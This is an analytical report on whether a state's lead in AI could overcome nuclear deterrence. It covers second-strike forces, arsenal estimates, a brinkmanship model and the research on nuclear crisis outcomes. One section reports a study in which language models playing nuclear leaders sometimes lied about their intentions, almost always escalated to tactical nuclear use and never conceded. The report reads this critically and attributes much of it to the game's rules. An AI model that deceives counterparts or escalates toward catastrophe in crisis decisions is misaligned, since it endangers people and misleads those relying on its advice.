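# Nuclear deterrence as a limit on what a lead in AI can coerce

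## The question and the terms it needs

Nuclear deterrence is the use of a nuclear threat to stop another state from doing something it has not yet done, above all from attacking. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since the late 1950s the strongest of them have had to assume that an all-out attack on a nuclear rival would bring a devastating reply. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how much a nuclear arsenal protects its owner. A state whose AI systems are far more capable and numerous than anyone else's might gain large economic and military advantages, but it is much less clear that it could then impose its will on a rival with a working nuclear arsenal.

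In this report, a state's AI lead is its advantage over its rivals in the capability and scale of its AI systems. The leader is the state with that advantage, and the target is the state it tries to coerce. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country that alone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. That country could set the equivalent of millions of first-rate scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and cyberattack, and could field millions of combat drones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that research workforce might have such an advantage, but it would still have to deal with its rivals' nuclear warheads.

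### Why retaliation matters more than warhead totals

The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cites this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), but adds that nuclear states still ask much more of their militaries. Between the superpowers, Brodie's idea became what strategists call mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, as Pimpale (2026) describes it in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters two opponents from striking if each has nuclear weapons that can survive the other's first strike.

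A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and that their owner can still use to retaliate. Counterforce means weapons and plans for hitting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities and industry. A disarming first strike is the most ambitious form of counterforce, an attack that aims to destroy or block all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival uses them.

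A disarming strike is difficult because it must destroy all of the target's warheads. Suppose it destroyed 95 per cent of the arsenal of a state with 620 warheads, as China has now. The remaining 31 could destroy a large number of cities if their crews could still launch them and they got through. The size of the target's arsenal also matters, since the same success rate against Russia's usable stockpile of 4,400 would leave 220. But even doubling the attacker's own arsenal would not help it destroy the remaining warheads if it did not know where they were.

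Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment set out this logic in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Lalwani said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both powers keep a second-strike force. Winter-Levy gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States loses its leverage on matters where Russia cares enough to run a nuclear risk.

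States protect their second-strike forces by spreading and hiding them. The United States splits its nuclear forces among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, an arrangement called a triad. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles. According to Winter-Levy, the United States never adopted them because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highways. Silos protect missiles with concrete, trucks protect them by moving, and submarines protect them by hiding in the ocean, so an attacker has to solve several unrelated technical problems at once.

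Much of the hardware is old and will stay in service for a long time. The United States is replacing every leg of its triad, but the programme is so late that Kristensen and Korda (*World nuclear forces*, 2026) expect the current land-based missile, the Minuteman III, to serve until at least 2050.

### The arsenals in 2026

The standard public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from a small team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington. The figures below are from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count since updated to the beginning of 2026. The military stockpile covers warheads the armed forces hold for use, and the total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

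| Country | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same world totals in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but they are not independent estimates, because Kristensen and Korda also write SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces. The quality of the estimates varies a lot by country. The American figure is based on numbers the US government declassified in 2024, while the North Korean figure is a judgement about how many warheads the country has assembled from material that might be enough for 90 or more. SIPRI also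 estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

China's arsenal is an example of a triad. In Kristensen and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), 509 warheads belong to land-based missiles, 72 to the missiles of six submarines, 20 to bombers and 19 to missiles that have yet to enter service. More than four-fifths of the total is on land, so China's ability to retaliate depends heavily on whether its silos and missile trucks would survive an attack. The same team thinks that China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from their launchers, and that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026. The stored warheads can deter an attacker only if they could survive a strike and then be loaded onto missiles.

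The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, suspect that this projection simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. The same line reaches 1,500 in 2035, a figure that the Pentagon published in 2022 and has left out of its reports since. They consider the path feasible but dependent on several unknowns:

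- how many silos China builds and loads;
- how many warheads it puts on each missile;
- how many submarines and bombers it fields, and with what load;
- whether it makes new plutonium, since existing stocks might support about 1,000 warheads but not a second thousand by 2035.

Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about the current projection. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted a little over 200. Even if the current projection comes true, SIPRI points out, China will still have only about a quarter as many warheads as either Russia or the United States.

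No treaty now caps any of these numbers. The United States and Russia signed New START, the last agreement to do so, in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda note that its expiry also ended the official declarations that outside analysts had used to check their estimates of American and Russian deployments.

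Nothing has replaced it. In September, Kimball (2026) complained in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear weapons since the expiry. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no treaty talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is by far the smallest.

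### If deterrence holds, and if it breaks

Goldstein and Salib argue that AGI will either leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world", or break it, in which case AGI gravely threatens international security no matter who wins.

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the loser of an AI race can lose a great deal of power. A nuclear threat works only if it is credible. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because protecting Ukraine was not worth a Russian nuclear strike on the United States. If the United States lost the AI race to China, Goldstein and Salib think it could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion of its own territory, but probably not for Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. China could expect to win proxy wars, and might start more of them. In their summary, the United States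 would lose the power to police the globe but keep the ability to defend its territory.

The second branch ends with one state that can threaten nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, and that could demand tribute or annex territory. Goldstein and Salib worry just as much about what other states might do before then. A state that saw its arsenal losing its value might give more people the authority to launch. It might build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Or it might threaten to bring on a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could stop. All of these raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Drawing on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists similarly warned that a state that fears AI will find its hidden weapons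 may feel that it has to use them before it loses them.

The fork is a good way into the problem, but its two branches can overlap. A rival that believes its deterrent is failing may build the dead hand even if its submarines are as safe as ever. The world would then face the dangers of the second branch as well as the constraints of the first. A deterrent can also survive in part. A leader might be able to cut the expected retaliation from several hundred warheads to a dozen. Strategists call this damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from a rival's retaliation without eliminating it. Whether a dozen warheads would still deter depends on the people who would have to accept the risk.

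### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in the 80,000 Hours interview, distinguish three ways in which a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

- **Destroy the weapons.** The leader would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, and hit them along with the silos and bomber bases. It would also have to be quick, because some states plan to launch on warning, firing their missiles once they detect an attack and before it lands.
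- **Block the order.** Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, people, procedures and links that warns of an attack and carries launch orders. If the leader could disable it, missiles might sit undamaged in their silos because nobody told their crews to fire.
- **Intercept the missiles.** With strong enough missile defences, the leader could let the target launch and shoot down what came.

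A leader can combine these routes. Pimpale observes that the better a state's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. The routes are still worth examining separately because each faces different obstacles. For example, getting better at listening for submarines does not help a state stop a warhead in flight.

Analysts disagree about whether AI could open any of these routes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim. According to Goldstein and Salib, he predicts that superintelligent systems will use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Pimpale, whose argument is about cost, thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think second-strike forces will very probably survive, because an attacker needs near-perfect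 success against opponents who will take countermeasures. An intermediate view is that today's arsenals protect a lagging state for some years, but that this time is useful only if the state spends it building up its own AI and better second-strike forces.

These people disagree about the speed of AI progress at least as much as about the physics. Speed matters because countermeasures take years to design and build. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump before rivals can react, could change the calculation. Goldstein and Salib, who are unsure of the answer themselves, warn of two opposite mistakes. The most common is to underrate how much AI could transform. The second most common is to assume an AI so powerful that it can do anything, which settles the question without examining actual weapons such as submarines.

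### The order of judgement

An analyst judging a case with a particular leader, target and demand does best to start with the demand. Many demands never come near the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state would rather risk nuclear use than accept what another state is doing to it. Compellence, which means using a threat to make a state do something, stop something or give something up, also differs from deterrence. The next thing to consider is the history of nuclear crises, which offers some evidence on whether states with larger arsenals have got their way.

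If the demand does touch the target's vital interests, meaning the stakes for which it would run a serious risk of nuclear war, the analyst has to estimate how much retaliation the target could deliver. This requires separate assessments of submarines at sea, missiles on land, missile defence and the links that carry the launch order. The combined estimate must also allow for a target that foresees the danger and adapts. The result is a range of possible retaliation, and to interpret it the analyst has to compare it with the amount of retaliation that the leader's government would accept.

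A leader that cannot or will not test the arsenal can still press its demands below the threshold, or turn to states without nuclear weapons and to allies that depend on another state's promise to defend them. Those states may respond by building arsenals of their own, and existing nuclear powers may enlarge theirs. The leader might also leave its rivals' weapons alone and outgrow them economically. That option takes the longest to judge because it depends on decades of economic growth as well as on the military balance.

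## What is being demanded, and who cares more

How much an AI lead helps a state coerce a rival can depend heavily on the demand. The leading state might easily get a nuclear-armed rival to stop jamming its satellites but have no chance of getting it to hand over a province. The analyst should therefore describe what the target must change, by when, how it would know that complying ends the threat, and what it would lose by complying. Here are four invented demands that one leading state might make of the same nuclear-armed target.

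| Demand | Deadline | How the target would know the threat is over | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jamming the leader's satellites | Days | The leader sends home the forces it moved for the crisis | A minor military advantage |
| Withdraw from a disputed island | Weeks | The leader signs a treaty on the island's status | Territory, and some standing at home |
| Close the largest AI data centres and admit inspectors | Months | Hard to say, since inspectors can always ask for more | Its chance of catching up |
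| Give up all nuclear weapons | Years | It could not know | Its means of resisting the next demand |

The last column matters most and is the easiest to get wrong. It should record how much the target itself values what is being demanded, which an analyst can try to infer from what the target has fought over, paid for or refused to trade in the past. The target's government may be unable to give up an island and stay in office, even if officials in the leading state consider the island worthless.

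### Compellence and deterrence

The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state that wants to deter announces what it will do if attacked and leaves the first move to the other side. A state that wants to compel usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side responds.

A deterrent threat can stand for decades without a deadline, but compellence needs one, because a target told to withdraw "or else" can otherwise keep promising to start tomorrow. The deadline can also be too short, since an army may be physically unable to leave in a day even if its government wants to comply.

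Compliance is also more visible when a threat demands action than when it demands restraint. A government that never attacks can claim it never meant to, but one that withdraws its troops after an ultimatum has obviously given in, and its rivals and its own public will notice. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives two more reasons, drawn from research on coercion, why compellence is harder than deterrence. People tend to be more resolved when they defend the status quo than when they try to change it, and a concession can leave the target materially weaker for the next dispute. The paper cites a review in which Robert Art and Kelly Greenhill concluded that nuclear compellence can succeed but is difficult and dangerous.

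Coercion also depends on assurance. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the target also believes it will not be hurt if it complies. A large AI lead makes the threat easier to believe but the assurance harder to believe. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the government that had made the deal. Whatever the reasons for that intervention, any government now asked to disarm knows of this example.

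### The promise to stop at one demand

The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why assurance is so difficult when power is shifting. War is destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. But no higher authority can hold a state to its word. If one side is getting stronger, it will later be able to reopen the settlement, and it cannot credibly promise not to, which Fearon called a commitment problem. The other side may therefore prefer to fight now.

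A state with a growing AI lead is close to a textbook case of a coercer whose target fears that one concession will lead to more demands. Suppose the leader demands something the target values at 3 on some scale. If the target expects nine more demands of the same size, it will treat the first as if it were worth 30. The leader may want only one concession, but it cannot easily prove this.

How bad the problem is depends on whether the leader's growth weakens the target's ability to retaliate. If the leader's economy grows tenfold while the target's submarines stay hidden, the target can refuse the second demand as firmly as the first. Its arsenal protects it from further demands, which the leader's promise cannot do. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will probably not end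 mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming strike would be extremely complex and nobody could test it under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, random movements, networks cut off from the internet and other means of delivery.

If he is right, the commitment problem is fairly mild for demands that leave the target's deterrent alone, such as the demand over the island. It is much worse for the demand over the data centres, because a target without advanced AI might be unable to hide its weapons from a leader that has it.

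### A contest in taking risks

No sane government would choose an all-out nuclear war over an island. Schelling argued that a nuclear threat could still help to win the island, because a government can threaten to raise the risk of a war that nobody chooses. It can put forces on alert, send warships close to the other side's, or give more officers the authority to fire. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The more common name is brinkmanship, and the usual comparison is with two drivers heading straight at each other, where the first to swerve loses.

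Robert Jervis argued that when both sides are vulnerable, these contests depend more on resolve than on the military balance. Sam Winter-Levy, in the 80,000 Hours interview, calls this a "balance of nerves". Robert Powell later turned the idea into formal games in which each state keeps raising the risk until one backs down or war breaks out.

A simplified version measures gains and losses relative to the situation before the crisis. The target loses L if it concedes and D in a nuclear war. The leader gains G if the target concedes and loses E in a nuclear war. The crisis ends in war with probability p.

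If the target stands firm and war does not come, assume that the leader gives up and the target loses nothing. Standing firm then costs it pD on average, and conceding costs L for certain. So the target stands firm as long as pD is less than L, or

p < L/D.

If the leader presses and war does not come, assume that it gets its way. Pressing is then worth (1 − p)G − pE on average, which is positive as long as

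p < G/(G + E).

Each of the two limits equals what a side gains by winning rather than yielding, divided by what it loses if the crisis ends in war rather than victory.

Now suppose L is 30, D is 100 and G is 5. The target cares six times as much about the island as the leader does. That is plausible if the target has had the island for centuries and the leader wants it for a radar station.

| Leader's loss in war (E) | Risk the leader tolerates | Risk the target tolerates | Who gives way first |
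|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 30% | Leader |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | Leader |
| 10 | 33% | 30% | Target |

A leader that cut its expected losses by four-fifths, which would be a remarkable military achievement, would still lose this contest. It would have to cut them by 88 per cent, to an E of about 11.7, for the two limits to be equal.

Other ways of winning look even less promising. With E at 100, the leader would need to value the island at about 43 instead of 5 to win. It could also try to frighten the target more by raising D, but D would have to reach 630 to bring the target's limit down to 4.8 per cent. That is impossible, because it would mean destroying the country six times over. Millions of combat drones would add little to what a few hundred warheads already threaten. For a given demand, an AI lead changes the contest mainly by lowering E, or by changing what people believe E to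 be.

### Beliefs about the leader's losses

The leader's decision depends on what its government thinks the country would suffer in a war. Nikita Lalwani, in the same 80,000 Hours interview, imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would accept this. A president with serious doubts would act as if E were still high, even if the system was right.

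The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the true value of E is 100 but the leader's government believes it is 10. The government will press until the risk of nuclear war reaches 33 per cent, and the target will stand firm until it reaches 30 per cent, so neither side will back down before then.

Even a leader that is right about E=10 gains little if it has to raise the risk to 30 per cent, because pressing is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10, or 0.5, a tenth of the prize. The leader does well only if the target realises early that it will lose and concedes while the risk is low. The leader would therefore like to demonstrate its capability, but if it reveals how it finds the target's submarines, the target will start fixing the weakness.

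The target can also be wrong. Karl Mueller stresses in a different chapter of Kreps and colleagues that fear of losing its deterrent can push a state to attack, whether or not the fear is justified.

### Where the model misleads

The model is useful for comparing stakes, but it makes strong assumptions. One is that both sides know all four quantities. If they did, the side with the lower limit would give in at once and there would be no crisis. Real governments are unsure of each other's resolve and have an incentive to exaggerate their own. In Powell's games, this uncertainty means that the more resolute side can lose, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and back down.

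In the model, p and E are also independent, but lowering E may raise p. The leader would face less damage if war came, but a target that fears for its arsenal may loosen control over it or fire early, which would make war more likely. A leader that believed E was close to zero might even strike without trying brinkmanship first.

People also don't weigh risks as the formula says they should. Many will take a gamble to avoid a loss that they would refuse for an equal gain. This helps the target, which is usually defending what it already has. A ruler who expects to be shot after a humiliating retreat may also have a personal L far above the country's. In the model, war is all or nothing, but a state might fire a single weapon to show that it is serious.

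Finally, the model includes only threats, not offers. An offer worth 10 to the target would reduce its net loss from conceding from 30 to 20, and its limit from 30 to 20 per cent. A leader that AI had made rich might find such an offer much cheaper than trying to lower E.

### The experiment on automated threats

Brinkmanship also depends on whether the other side believes the risk is real. In the comparison with two drivers, one can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether handing the launch decision to a computer would work the same way, since a computer has no survival instinct to stop it from launching a suicidal nuclear strike.

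The survey scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such an attack, and said whether they would support Britain doing so.

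The researchers ran this three times. The first sample was 800 members of the British public in September 2023. The second, about 1,060 people in February 2024, read a milder text that left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third was 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, who each read both versions in random order.

| Sample | Did automation make the threat more credible? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
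|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% |
| Public, 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| MPs, 2024 | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first of the three samples clearly supports both claims. The result for MPs is slightly odd, because automation made them more cautious without changing their estimate of the risk. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

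The experiment measures what automation adds to a nuclear threat, not whether nuclear threats work in general. In the first sample, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line, depending on the version. The text also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the main argument might be over whether to believe this. Survey respondents, even MPs, also don't put their own cities at risk by answering.

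The threat the respondents faced is also hard to classify. Russia was deterring NATO from intervening, but one could equally say it was compelling NATO to abandon a promise to defend Estonia. Because of this ambiguity, which the researchers acknowledge, their results cannot show whether automation helps more with deterring or with compelling.

The finding is, at best, only partly good news for a state with an AI lead. Automation makes the risk of war seem larger or harder to control, but it does not lower E. A lagging target could also use automation against the leader, and it would not need advanced AI, since the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system during the Cold War.

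### Nuclear crises between AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human decision-makers with three language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level move more escalatory than the player had intended.

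At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear-level move, which includes threats and alerts, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a time limit, mostly by escalating much further.

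One result fits the brinkmanship model well. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in its open-ended games, with 57 per cent of total nuclear power, but this did not help because its opponents had learned that it would not use that force.

But the game's rules explain a lot of the escalation. The player who chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a player who gained enough of it won. Threats of strategic nuclear attack counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring didn't penalize the destruction of cities. If both players launched all-out war in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a player who did so alone could win. In terms of the model above, Payne's rules set D and E far too low.

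The instructions also discouraged concessions. One scenario told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Others warned that backing down would make allies defect. A model that never concedes under these instructions may simply be following them.

The effect of deadlines is uncertain too, because the games with time limits used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also gives conflicting accounts of GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars, attributing both to the accident rule in the main text but to the model's own choice in several footnotes.

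The tournament therefore provides almost no evidence about how human governments respond to nuclear threats. It is better evidence about the models, and it gives a government that wants AI advice in a crisis a reason to test whether adding a deadline changes the advice.

### The usual error

The leader's advantages in computing power, drones and economic growth do not show how much either side cares about the demand. The most common mistake in this part of the analysis is to find those advantages overwhelming and conclude that the target will have to give in. Even if the historical record showed that states with larger arsenals tended to win their crises, that would not settle a case in which the stakes were very unequal.

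A nuclear-armed target cannot refuse everything. If the leader is still fully vulnerable, with E at 100 and G at 5, but the demand is the satellite jamming, a loss of only 3 for the target, then the target tolerates a risk of 3 per cent and the leader 4.8 per cent. The target therefore gives way, unless it sees the demand as the first of ten.

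## Whether nuclear superiority has won crises

In the brinkmanship model, a state gains an edge by lowering E, its own expected loss in a nuclear war. Nuclear superiority, meaning a larger arsenal than the opponent's, might lower E because a state with more warheads can aim more of them at the opponent's weapons. If superior states have won more crises for that reason, a state leading in AI might also win more by using AI to lower E. Political scientists have studied the crises since 1945 to test whether superior states win more often, and they still disagree.

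### The rival findings

The dispute took its present form in January 2013, when the journal *International Organization* published two articles with nearly opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He drew them from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, an academic catalogue that classes each participant's outcome as a victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat, and he counted only a victory as success. The crises involved 26 pairs of opponents, and he entered each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and whether a state had a secure second-strike force, he found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

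Kroenig's later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, from his 2018 book, also uses 52 observations and finds that superior states are more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. If this ratio compares simple win rates, it depends on very few cases. The 26 inferior sides can have won only once or twice in total, because if they had won three times, the 26 superior sides would need more than 30 wins. One more victory for an inferior state would cut the ratio by at least a third.

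In the other article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied threats instead of crises. They examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force, and they counted a threat as successful if the target complied. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats from states without nuclear weapons. Their 2017 book covers 50 threats by nuclear states. Downes and Glaser (2024) report in *Compelling with the Bomb* that the book finds a larger arsenal did not help against a nuclear-armed target either.

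Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of the book, explains why. A target gives way if the other side could take what it wants by force or make refusal too painful. Nuclear weapons are of little use for taking things. They can cause pain, but Sechser and Fuhrmann think threats to use them are rarely credible, because the state making the demand seldom has much at stake, usually has conventional forces that would suffice, and would face an enormous international backlash if it carried out the threat.

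*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) compared how states with and without nuclear weapons fared in crises. Nuclear states were more likely to prevail against non-nuclear opponents, and these crises were much shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. When both sides had nuclear weapons, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

| Study | Material | Nuclear cases | Success | Finding |
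|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal, 2009 | Crises, 1945–2000 | 79 pairs of states in 36 crises, with at least one side nuclear | Prevailing in the crisis | Advantage over non-nuclear states, little or none over nuclear ones |
| Kroenig, 2013 and 2018 | Crises between nuclear states, 1946–2001 | 26 pairs in 20 crises | Victory only | Superior side over ten times as likely to succeed |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013 and 2017 | Threats to compel, 1918–2001 | 50 threats in 39 cases | Target complies | No advantage |

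### Crises, threats and winners

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. A state that deters an attack during a crisis may count as a winner in Kroenig's data, but it does not appear in Sechser and Fuhrmann's because it has compelled nobody. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence, and so treat weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions. This objection weakens Kroenig's result as evidence about compellence, but it does not show that superiority is useless for compellence.

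Most of the cases each side uses involve no nuclear threat. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, assumes that an arsenal influences every crisis its owner enters, even if no one mentions it. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt this, and test it by including every military threat made by a nuclear state. That is a reasonable way to test whether having nuclear weapons helps in general, but as Downes and Glaser point out, it cannot show how often nuclear threats work.

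It is also hard to decide who won a crisis. The dataset codes each outcome as a one or a zero, but the right code can depend on intentions that historians may dispute. In 1995 China held military exercises opposite Taiwan, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. Both the ICB project and Kroenig count the outcome as an American victory. That is fair if China was about to invade. If China only wanted to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence, both sides got something they wanted.

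### Kroenig's numbers under a second look

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-ran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft from a few months after his article. They began with the double entries. The second entry for each pair adds almost no information, because if the United States defeats the Soviet Union, we already know that the Soviet Union lost. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the two entries for each pair, but an error in his data file, which Sechser and Fuhrmann also found, produced 17 groups instead of 26.

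The correction made the margin of error about 43 per cent larger and raised the p-value, which is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if superiority made no difference. Kroenig's original p-value was 0.003. Correcting the groups raised it to 0.039, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 limit for significance. Even 0.072 may be too low, because several pairs can come from one crisis and so may not be independent. Britain and the United States, for example, were allies facing the same Soviet government. The result also lost significance when the researchers dropped Britain and France.

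These corrections don't change Kroenig's estimate of the effect, but they make it less certain. A p-value of 0.072 is weak evidence for an effect, and it doesn't show that there is none.

The researchers also challenged individual entries:

- France appears in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although Kroenig's own data give it no warheads.
- Israel appears in the 1967 war, although the CIA's director said at the time that there were no nuclear weapons in the area.
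- The United States appears as a party to the 1964 Congo crisis, although it only helped Belgium with a rescue mission.
- Kroenig calls the Korean War crisis of 1950 a stalemate for the Soviet Union, where the ICB project recorded a Soviet victory.
- India counts as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, although estimates of the two arsenals overlapped.

Their other two proposals were to treat the Taiwan crisis and the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 as stalemates. Some of the changes are more convincing than others. It is a fact that France had no nuclear weapons, but whether Moscow won in Korea depends on how one interprets its aims.

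To allow for such doubts, Higgins and colleagues simulated datasets in which each change had a given chance of being right. A 5 per cent chance was enough to make Kroenig's result insignificant even at a looser limit of 0.10, though its original p-value of 0.072 did not have to rise much to cross that limit. When they considered only the 1950 and 1969 outcomes, the chance had to be about 50 per cent to make the result insignificant.

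States with more warheads were almost always stronger in other ways too, and no recoding can fix this problem. Conventional superiority went with nuclear superiority in every case except the Angolan war and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The data include no democracy that was conventionally stronger than its opponent but had fewer warheads. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of warheads from the effect of general power statistically. When the researchers replaced Kroenig's continuous measure of conventional strength with a yes-or-no measure, the p-value rose to 0.38.

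States with a secure second-strike force were more likely to win crises, and this result stayed significant at the 5 per cent level in all but two versions of the analysis. It fits the idea that the survivability of weapons matters more than their number. But it comes from the same 26 pairs, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

Kroenig defended the ICB data as well-established and maintained his conclusion in his 2018 chapter. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) presented his article as a synthesis of two older views, one stressing superiority and the other resolve, and he does not claim that warheads alone decide crises.

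### Demands that never became crises

A dataset of crises leaves out every demand that the target granted at once and every demand that a state never made because it expected a refusal. This selection effect can hide a large benefit of nuclear superiority.

| | With nuclear superiority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals concede at the first request | 60 | 20 |
| The state never asks | 30 | 70 |
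| The dispute becomes a crisis | 10 | 10 |
| The state wins the crisis | 4 | 4 |
| Success rate in the dataset | 40% | 40% |
| Aims achieved | 64 | 24 |

A researcher who looked only at the crises would conclude that superiority made no difference, even though it gained the state 40 more of its aims. Looking only at crises can also make superiority seem more useful than it was. If a superior state enters only crises that are easy to win, it will win most of them even if its arsenal has no effect on the outcomes.

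Selection also affects which states end up in a crisis. A weak state that cares little about the dispute has usually conceded before the crisis begins, so the weak states that remain tend to be unusually determined. Downes and Glaser describe a 2023 study by Fanlo and Sukin that uses this effect to explain why states with small arsenals can make credible threats against much stronger opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states made threats only when the stakes were highest and found no sign of it, but a critic has questioned how they measured the stakes.

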